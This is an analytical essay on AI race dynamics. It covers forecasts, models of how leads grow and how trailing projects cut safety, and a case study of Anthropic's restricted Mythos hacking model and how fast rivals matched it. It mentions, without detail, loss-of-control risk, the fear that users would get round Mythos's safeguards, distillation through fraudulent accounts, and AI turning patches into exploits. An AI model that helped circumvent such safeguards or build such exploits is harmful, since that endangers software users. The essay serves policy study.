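The revisions have mostly been about timing. In November 2025 the writers added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been the most likely year for human-level general AI in their forecasts, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable trends had moved at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted. In July they raised the figure to about 75 percent.

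Their forecasts then moved earlier, with Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace all of a leading company's programmers shifting from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, moved the dates slightly earlier again.

The largest change came in November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4 percent. They now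 expect AI to replace human AI researchers during 2027, and they see a 35 to 65 percent chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

This changes how much a lead of a given length is worth, but it doesn't test the scenario's guesses about the size of leads. If the efficiency of AI software now doubles every three months instead of every six, a six-month lead is a fourfold advantage in efficiency instead of a twofold one. Lifland and colleagues also warn that China could probably steal the recipe for training an AI that replaces human researchers, and perhaps the model itself, so the lead may become more valuable when it is easiest to lose.

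### When a lead feeds itself

Sytsma asks when an economic lead lasts. In the model, two groups of countries produce goods with capital, human workers and AI that can do any job a human can. The leader starts with a temporary advantage in AI quality, in how widely it uses AI, and in chips. After this advantage fades, which takes 3 to 24 months, the remaining gap either closes or widens. Sytsma calls it a decisive economic advantage if the gap reinforces itself, so that nothing the follower can realistically do will restore the balance in time.

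When chips are plentiful, the heart of the model is two equations. Let x be the gap in AI quality and z the gap in AI use, both on a logarithmic scale. With the signs arranged so that a and b are rates of erosion:

dx/dt = βz − ax

dz/dt = ρx − bz

Here a is the rate at which imitation shrinks the quality gap, and b is the rate at which the gap in use closes as the follower adopts AI. The leader learns from using its AI at rate β, and better AI leads to wider use at rate ρ. If a and b are positive, the gaps shrink when ab > βρ and widen when ab < βρ.

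In one of Sytsma's examples, AI progress stalls. With a = b = 0.25, β = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, ab (0.0625) exceeds βρ (0.005), and the follower catches up. In another, the leader learns very quickly from use. With a = b = 0.2 and β = ρ = 0.9, βρ (0.81) exceeds ab (0.04), and the lead grows even though imitation is quite fast.

In the model, a software intelligence explosion makes the parameter *a* negative, because a better AI then widens the quality gap faster than imitation narrows it. When *a* is negative, the lead always grows. A shortage of chips limits how widely the leader can use its AI, but the lead can still grow if the leader spends enough of its extra income on more chips.

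Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn from wide ranges. The gap closed in about 20 percent of them, and in about half the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. With a gap that large, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income each year. When investment responded quickly, the hundredfold gap appeared in 46 percent of simulations with a three-month head start and 62 percent of those with a two-year head start. The share in which the gap closed stayed near 20 percent throughout, so a longer head start made lasting leads larger but not more common.

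These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the range of values Sytsma chose to simulate. Sytsma drew the yearly rate at which a quality gap feeds itself from a uniform distribution between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five-eighths of the simulations include a software explosion by assumption. Of these roughly 2,500 cases, 1,942 reached the hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 of the other 1,500 or so. The results therefore depend mostly on whether AI progress will feed itself faster than imitation spreads it, which the model cannot determine. The upper limit of 0.50 also assumes that a quarter of the leader's speed-up survives imitation, and Sytsma offers no data for that share.

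There is strong historical evidence that rivals imitate leaders by hiring their staff, reading their papers, buying their products and stealing their designs. Sytsma's fastest rate of imitation would halve a quality gap in a little over two years, and a rate of 0.14 would halve it in five. Both are slow compared with a software doubling time of one or two months, so a software explosion could widen the lead faster than imitation closes it. But the theft in *AI 2027* closes most of a gap in one morning, and Sytsma's equations don't include such sudden losses.

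A secret project is in a worse position than the follower in the model because it can't sell its AI openly or learn from millions of users. But a large state can fund its own secret project and may learn a good deal from whatever civilian AI the agreement permits. The more widely the sanctioned side uses its AI, the more chances the secret project has to copy it.

Even an explosion doesn't bring economic dominance quickly. The simulations that had one and reached the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to get there. Sytsma also assumes that people keep control of their AI and that nobody misuses it, so the model doesn't measure absolute harm.

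A follower that expects an explosion has reason to act early. Sytsma tested the effect of the follower restricting the leader's technology and hardware once the leader's income is five times its own. The strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without an explosion, but in only 12 percent of the cases with one. A government that saw its chance of catching up disappear might consider force as well as these economic measures.

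### Outproducing a nuclear state and neutralizing it

An economic lead is a ratio, so a country that makes 90 percent of the world's goods benefits from its lead even though other countries make the remaining 10 percent. Disarming a nuclear state is different because success depends on the number of weapons that survive.

Suppose a state has 200 warheads that could reach the leader's cities, and the leader can stop each one 99 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the leader has a 13 percent chance of stopping them all, and on average two get through. For a 90 percent chance of stopping them all, the leader would need to stop each one about 99.95 percent of the time. The leader could not test the whole system in advance against an opponent trying to defeat it.

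AI might make disarming an opponent easier. Better analysis could find submarines and mobile missiles, and hackers might disrupt the systems that carry launch orders. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine undersea drones that follow every enemy missile submarine and attack at the same moment, along with new interceptors. But they suggest the submarine attack might need a few thousand drones, which someone would have to design, build and deploy. The opponent might notice, and it has cheaper responses, such as keeping more submarines at sea, using older equipment that hackers can't reach, or preparing to launch at the first sign of attack. A single submarine that the drones missed could also carry dozens of warheads, so failures to destroy individual warheads might not be independent.

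The leader's factories and armed forces would therefore limit how fast it could disarm a rival, however fast its software improved. The most dangerous period might come before the leader was ready, when the other government could see that it was losing its deterrent but could still use it. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the American AI warns that China might notice an attempt to win outright and go to war, possibly with nuclear weapons.

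A leader could bomb a secret data center without trying to destroy the host country's nuclear arsenal, but the government could then retaliate, including with nuclear weapons. Even a thousandfold lead in software would not make attacking a nuclear state safe until the leader had deployed a working defense. A much smaller lead might be enough against a company, or against a state that has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally.

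## Why projects that fall behind may cut safety

The danger from a trailing project depends partly on how carefully its developers work. Testing a system and holding back a doubtful version both take time, and a developer that is behind has less of it. If falling behind makes developers careless, a leader that pulls further ahead might make its hidden rivals more dangerous, at least for absolute harms such as loss of control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Economists and political scientists have modeled this pressure in several ways, and many of their models extend or respond to a short paper from 2013.

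### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

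A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. The team behind can accept defeat or cut its safety enough to overtake the leader.

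1. If the leader wins with safety s, the laggard's expected payoff is s(1 − e).
2. To overtake, the laggard must choose a safety level below s − D. Its expected payoff is then just under s − D.
3. Overtaking is worthwhile if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.
4. The leader can therefore raise its safety to D/e without tempting the laggard. With any more safety it would lose the race, and with any less it would run extra risk for nothing. Once D is at least e, the leader can choose complete safety.

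With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 percent. The laggard gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by accepting defeat and can get no more than 0.2 by overtaking. If enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2 with the same lead, and the risk is 80 percent. Complete safety requires a lead of 0.5 when enmity is 0.5, and a lead of 1 when enmity is 1.

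This is a good argument for giving a sanctioned project a large lead, since the project can use the lead to absorb its safety tax, the extra time or computing power that a safer way of building AI requires. But the model measures a lead by how much safety the leader can gain by using it, and nobody knows how to convert that into months or chips.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so a high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

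| What each team knows | μ = 2, e = 1 | μ = 1, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

In this model, the danger is never greater when teams know no one's capability, including their own, than when they know their own or everyone's. A team that doesn't know where it stands has an even chance of already being ahead, and if it is, cutting safety only adds danger to a race it would have won anyway. Whether teams are safer knowing only their own capability or everyone's depends on the case. If teams know only their own, the weak ones take the most risk, so the winner is reckless only when every team is weak. If they know everyone's, a close second team is enough to make the winner reckless.

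The number of teams matters too. In the right-hand case, five teams that knew nobody's capability would run a 60 percent risk instead of none. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources toward speed, and above a critical number of companies they all race even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them.

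In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A state with score k wins with probability e^(mk) divided by the sum of that term for both states, where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 6, a state with a score 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 77 percent of the time. When m is low, cutting corners improves a state's chances only a little, so states take more care. In the paper's main simulation, knowing the rival's capability is more dangerous than not knowing it only when m is above about 6. In less decisive races, knowing it makes the race safer, because a state that can see it is far behind has little reason to take risks.

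Their example of a gamble made in ignorance is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force estimated that they would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States believed it was behind, so it built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four.

Neither paper solves the case of a secret AI project, whose developers could follow the leader's public releases while the leader would not know how far behind they were, or that they existed.

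### When the loser's AI can also cause a disaster

In the 2013 model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues reason in a footnote that a team whose dangerous AI came first would by definition have won. The model therefore assumes that a reckless project that has fallen behind is harmless, so it can't be used to show that a lead makes secret projects harmless.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give the laggard's safety level in the same race as (1 − e) × D/e while the lead, D, is smaller than e, and 1 − e once it is larger. In the 2013 model, the laggard's carelessness has no consequences. But if the laggard finishes its AI anyway, at the same safety level, and either AI can independently cause a disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster is the product of the two safety levels.

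| Lead D | Enmity e | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Risk if only the winner's AI counts | Risk if both count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% | 92% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

A bigger lead makes the leading project safe but does little to make the trailing one safer. With enmity of 0.5, the trailing project's safety never rises above 0.5, however far ahead the leader is.

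The last column holds the teams' choices fixed, but in reality they would change. A project that knew it had lost, and that its own AI could still kill its own people, would have a reason to slow down and be careful. Whether it did would depend on why it was still working. A secret project has reasons to hurry even if it can't finish first. Each extra month gives inspectors another chance to find it, and it may still value catching up. It also has few chips to spare for safety tests, and it cannot invite outside experts to check its work.

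Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model so that states can adjust their safety choices when the loser's safety counts for up to half of the total. The risk rises as the loser's share grows, whatever the states know about each other, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution and so chooses less of it. If the states know nobody's capability, enmity is 0.9 and the shares are equal, each state chooses 55 percent of the safety it would choose if only the winner's safety counted, unless the cap on safety applies. The extension still understates absolute harm because it takes a weighted average. With equal shares, a perfectly safe leader and a laggard with a safety level of 0.5 would average to a 25 percent risk, but the leader's caution does not make the laggard's pathogen or runaway AI any less likely to escape.

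Later models have kept versions of the same assumption. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. The chance of disaster depends only on how far the more advanced company is ahead of that knowledge. In the equilibrium with restraint, the leader advances to a chosen distance and then pauses, while the follower always races until it catches up. The follower's racing adds no risk until then, because the model assigns no hazard to a trailing AI. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for longer, since a company that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

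In Gan's model, the follower can also cause a catastrophe once its AI can automate the work of machine learning engineers. Gan assumes the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader, so at the same capability, a year of safety research would cut the leader's monthly chance of causing a catastrophe to about 36 percent of its earlier level and the follower's to about 60 percent. If only the leader adopts a monthly limit on risk, its own chance of causing a catastrophe falls, but the chance for the world rises because the follower can catch up when both systems are highly capable. These numbers are illustrative. Gan's baseline also stops counting the risk from both countries once one of them reaches AI that surpasses human experts in every field, which in effect assumes that the winner can then make the loser safe.

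### Laggards that give up and laggards that gamble

Some theorists expect a project to stop if it falls far enough behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues see an example of this in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have agreed not to build nuclear weapons. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build them but could see how far ahead the nuclear powers were, and decided a race would be futile. North Korea, whose enmity was more intense, went ahead.

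*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. At each step, a state can wait, use a weak version that it understands well, or use the strongest version it can build. Until one state wins, either can cause a disaster that hurts both. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a chance of winning, it gambles on the strongest version it can build. In that case, the world becomes safer when the laggard catches up, because the laggard can then get the same performance from a version it understands better.

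In the model, making a technology safer can backfire. In one example with enmity of 0.3, the laggard can hold back as long as its strongest version has more than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster on each use. If research cuts that chance to just under 17 percent, both states use their strongest versions at every stage, and the overall risk jumps. Further improvements then reduce it again. A leader that published half-finished safety methods could therefore tempt a hidden rival to go ahead. This is less of a concern if the rival would go ahead anyway, since any improvement then reduces the risk.

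A secret project that falls behind under an international agreement is more likely to take risks to catch up than to give up. Governments that thought the race was hopeless would have little reason to break the agreement, so secret projects come disproportionately from determined governments. The reassuring prediction that projects will give up when they fall behind is therefore weaker for secret projects than for laggards in general, although a larger lead for the sanctioned project might still reduce the number of secret ones.

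### Sharing discoveries to keep a laggard out

A leader could also give the laggard a reason to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two states whose research brings steady benefits and might at any point produce "transformative" AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. Research also sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. In the bargain it studies, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap between them stays constant, and if either side breaks the bargain, they race.

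Sharing discoveries with a laggard often works better than paying it not to race. If the leader only paid, the gap would grow until the laggard could no longer threaten to race, and the leader would stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse the deal. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to punish a leader that cheats.

When ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up with or without a bargain. When they are worth more and the final prize is large, a bargain may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a bargain works only when the lead is two discoveries. With a lead of one, the laggard prefers to race, and with three or more, the leader prefers not to share. But if accidents would harm the leader enough, it will keep sharing however far ahead it is, to stop the laggard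 from causing them.

The bargain can hold even if the leader has no way to check on the laggard. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries, and the leader finds out only if there is an accident. The laggard still prefers to comply if the breakthrough is probably far off, or if accidents are likely or harmful enough. Otherwise it would cheat, so the leader refuses to share. Experts now expect rapid progress in AI, so the first condition looks hard to meet.

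Stafford and Trager again cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. Under it, nuclear powers promised civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and nine have done so, though alliances with nuclear powers also explain some of that restraint. But some studies found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. Sharing AI technology has the same problem, perhaps in a worse form, because a shared training method would immediately help a hidden project.

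### Evidence from experiments and companies

These models assume that people respond to falling behind by taking risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this on 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

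Both preregistered hypotheses failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60 percent, and a separate measure of players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The finding in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. The clearest pattern in that analysis was imitation. A rival's unsafe choice raised by 80 to 90 percent the odds that a player would choose unsafe development in the next round.

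Being ahead or behind had a weaker effect. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen unsafe development and the rival had not, the estimated odds of another unsafe choice rose slightly with the player's lead. Unsafe choices also improved a player's position, and winners had made them more often than losers. The setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people treat risks to everyone.

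Fernández Domingos and Han describe the direct evidence from actual technology projects as limited. The best-known historical case is the Manhattan Project. The physicist Edward Teller feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations made this look very unlikely, but some scientists still worried about it until the first test. Fear of a German bomb was part of the reason for going ahead, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. But the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, so the race cannot explain all of those risks.

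Recent events among AI companies are just as hard to interpret. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive declared an internal "Code Red" after Google's Gemini passed ChatGPT on important benchmarks. The company moved resources away from other planned products, which shows that falling behind changed its priorities but not that it cut safety work. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for slowing the development of AI capabilities, and that the heads of several rival companies soon supported the idea. But public support is easy to give and doesn't show how much testing a company does.

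A comparison of leading and trailing developers would have to separate the effect of falling behind from other causes of differences in safety work. Heavy spending on safety may put a company behind, and skipping tests may put one ahead, which would hide the effect of falling behind. Trailing companies also tend to have fewer chips and staff, so they may do less safety work in total even if they devote the same share of their resources to it. Their systems may be less capable and so need fewer tests for dangerous abilities. National laws and founders' beliefs about risk also differ, and what a company publishes about safety may not match what it does. The ranking itself is uncertain because companies keep their newest systems private for a time.

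Any such comparison would also cover only companies that work in the open, where customers, journalists and regulators can punish a careless release. A secret project faces none of that pressure, so even good evidence that trailing companies are as careful as leading ones would be only weak reassurance about it.

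## Claude Mythos and the size of real leads in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a lead much as a sanctioned project should under the argument about secret projects. It had trained a model unusually good at breaking into software and expected rivals to have the same skill soon, and it gave the model to defenders first. No treaty applied, and the rivals worked in the open. The episode therefore tests only one part of the argument, whether a leader can turn a few months' advantage into protection before others catch up.

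### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but did not release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), access went to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were to search their own products and widely used open-source code for security flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

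Anthropic's progress report of May 22, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), put the partners' total at more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and Mythos rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 62 percent as real and serious. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be real and serious.

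Fixing them went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, and 75 had a fix, which is 14 percent of those reported and about 2 percent of the likely total. The program was only six weeks old, and the count misses fixes that maintainers made quietly. But some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counted flaws of every severity and found that maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596, or 6 percent. Companies repairing their own code did better. Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a public Claude model.

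On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. A week later, after nine weeks of restricted access to the Mythos class, it released Fable 5, the first publicly available model of that class, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. The model's hacking skill remained restricted, because the public version passed cybersecurity questions to an older model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Vetted partners received the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.

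In mid-June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model because it feared that hostile users would get around the safeguards (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company suspended both models for everyone. The government first restored access for more than 100 American companies and agencies, then lifted the remaining controls at the end of the month. Defenders in other countries could therefore use the leader's newest model only while the US government allowed it.

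### How far ahead Mythos was

In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combining about fifteen tests into a single index. Most of the tests measure how well a model can exploit a flaw it already knows about. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. That figure does not measure its lead over rivals. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was itself about three months ahead of the trend, and an early version of Mythos had scored close to GPT-5.5. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), likewise described a step up in a field that was already improving fast.

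Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos's lead in finding flaws, the half of the work that matters most to defenders. Among 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing also brought a surge of spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for the search. The maintainers of curl, heavily audited code that other AI tools had already scanned, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos. Epoch AI thought Mythos's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

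This weakens Glasswing as evidence for the value of a lead. If much of the protection came from money and attention, a government could get that protection using models its rivals also have.

### Patching against diffusion

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted on June 2 that many other developers would have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months. The first serious candidate came about ten weeks later, in mid-August, when the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Z.ai at first gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but before long anyone could download the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues judged that the model could build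 complete attacks on its own, as Mythos could, and that Z.ai had released it without meaningful safeguards.

The defenders' head start therefore lasted between four and five months. Under the timing condition in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Glasswing's first partners had about 18 weeks to put protection in place. The water, power and healthcare organizations that joined in June had about ten weeks. By convention, someone who finds a flaw gives the software's makers 90 days before publishing it. For a flaw reported on June 2, that period ended on August 31, after Z.ai's announcement.

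Users also have to install a patch once it is written. Most attacks use known flaws that the victim has not yet patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), because technical staff have to test each update first and many updates mean taking a system offline. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, but turning a fix into an attack used to take scarce experts, which protected users who were slow to update. Anthropic found in June that advanced models had largely removed that obstacle. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 turned fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Digital Today, citing a Google report, described real attackers using one newly disclosed flaw after 20 hours and another in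 less than ten.

The many patches that a leader sets off protect people who install them at once but temporarily expose everyone else. The speed of installation therefore matters as much as the length of the lead. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools, while about 200 organizations had them. It had also warned at the launch that defending the world's networks might take years.

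Some commentators concluded that restricting Mythos had been irrelevant. The title of a piece in the security newsletter Risky Business, *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, sums up that view. It goes a little far, since Mozilla and others fixed a great many flaws before GLM-5.3 arrived. But the head start was short, and most of the defenders who needed it never got it.

### How large the measured gaps are

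Most estimates of a gap come from finding the earliest leading model that reached the follower's score on some set of tests, then counting the months between the two releases. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, for example, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 matches GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released 3.4 months before.

Nearly all the recent estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones that users can reach only through the developer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* does this with the institute's own hacking tests. Epoch AI does it on a broad index of general ability and on a hacking index, the latter reported by Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *How far behind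 are open models?* covers 17 tests, including eight private ones whose questions outsiders cannot see. One estimate, also from Epoch AI, compares countries instead, and Mahmood (2026) used it in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* to tell a congressional committee in April how far Chinese models trail American ones.

| Source | Follower and leader | Measure | Gap in months |
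|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open model and best public closed ones | General ability | about 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed | General ability | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Best open model and closed ones | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed | Public tests | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed | Private tests | 8 to 10 |
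| Mahmood, April 2026 | Chinese and American | General ability, average since 2023 | 7 |

Part of the difference comes from the tests. Developers can tune a model to public questions, on purpose or by accident, which would make followers look better than they are. Easy tests also make followers look better. GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on a hacking test called CyberGym, but Epoch AI already considered that test close to its ceiling, which leaves a better model little room to score higher.

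The size of the measured lead also depends on which model counts as the leader. Raschka compares open models with closed ones that the public can use, while Epoch AI's hacking index includes Mythos Preview, which the public never got access to. Closed models had also just jumped ahead in hacking.

The measured gap also depends on timing, because it is smallest on the day a strong open model appears and grows until the next one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds the widest gap, almost ten months, with a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* dates the smallest gap to the following month, when DeepSeek released its next model. The two use different tests, but a figure that can change so much in a month is a poor basis for a treaty.

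The estimates for GLM-5.3 also seem to conflict. Fasano and colleagues describe it as having the ability that made Mythos alarming, less than five months after Mythos. Barry puts it six to seven months behind the closed models. Counting back from August, that would make it level with those of January or February, before Mythos existed. These estimates can both be true, because an index averages many skills, while an attacker needs only enough skill for the job. Absolute harm depends on when a follower reaches the dangerous level, which can happen well before it catches up on average.

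The hacking gap AISI measured had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 but was shrinking. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that a smaller gap leaves defenders less time to prepare.

### What shortens a lead and what lengthens it

The method American companies complain about most is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A follower opens many accounts, sends the leading model millions of questions, and trains its own model to imitate the answers. It can also use the leading model to sort its training data and grade its own model's work. This costs far less than discovering the methods behind the answers. According to Mahmood, Anthropic reported that Chinese developers had made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that one company, MiniMax, accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges.

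Nobody knows how many months distillation saves. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, concedes that the effect is hard to estimate but thinks distillation may explain why Chinese models stay a steady few months behind, because independent invention would be unlikely to produce such a regular gap. The regularity is weak evidence for this, because followers who only read published papers and hired experienced staff would also trail by a fairly steady interval.

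Theft can shorten a lead more abruptly. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing more than two thousand pages of the company's AI secrets. Unlike a stolen model, such documents are useful only to skilled people.

Followers also get chips. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies also rent banned chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which is legal because US law controls the sale of chips but not their remote use. But according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. This sevenfold advantage has so far come with a lead of months, which suggests that methods spread quickly enough to make up for much of the difference in chips.

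Keeping a model private may lengthen a lead. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for weeks before telling the public about it. On a test of complete simulated attacks, Mythos succeeded 29 percent of the time, while Opus 4.8, a public Claude model from the same spring, succeeded 17 percent of the time. Anyone who compared only public models would have underrated Anthropic's position. Holding a model back also prevents distillation, because a follower can't open thousands of false accounts with a service that has 50 vetted customers, though it doesn't stop a thief or an insider. Some Chinese developers also seem to be holding back their best models, so the gap for open models may overstate how far behind China is.

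### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

In *2028* (2026), published in May, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers stay close by obtaining American chips and distilling American models. If governments closed both routes, it contends, the gap in chips would lead to a gap in models, which would keep growing because AI now helps to build its successors.

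Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, governments have acted, and China gets the abilities of a new American model a year or two later. In the other, governments have not acted, and Chinese models are a few months behind but spread through China's economy and armed forces faster than American models spread at home. Anthropic expects a long lead to deter aggression, give democracies time to set rules, and improve the prospects for safety talks with China.

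Anthropic sells the models that Chinese companies copy and compete with, and the policies it recommends would handicap those competitors. This interest is a reason to check each step of its argument, though it does not make the argument wrong.

Anthropic responds to two objections. The first is that export controls push China to build its own chip industry faster. Anthropic replies that China was already spending heavily before the controls and is still years behind. The second is that scarcity forces Chinese researchers to find better methods. Anthropic replies that finding better methods also takes computing power, so the side with more chips will find more. This is plausible for large experiments, but it seems to conflict with the research MIRI cites, in which most recent innovations needed very little hardware.

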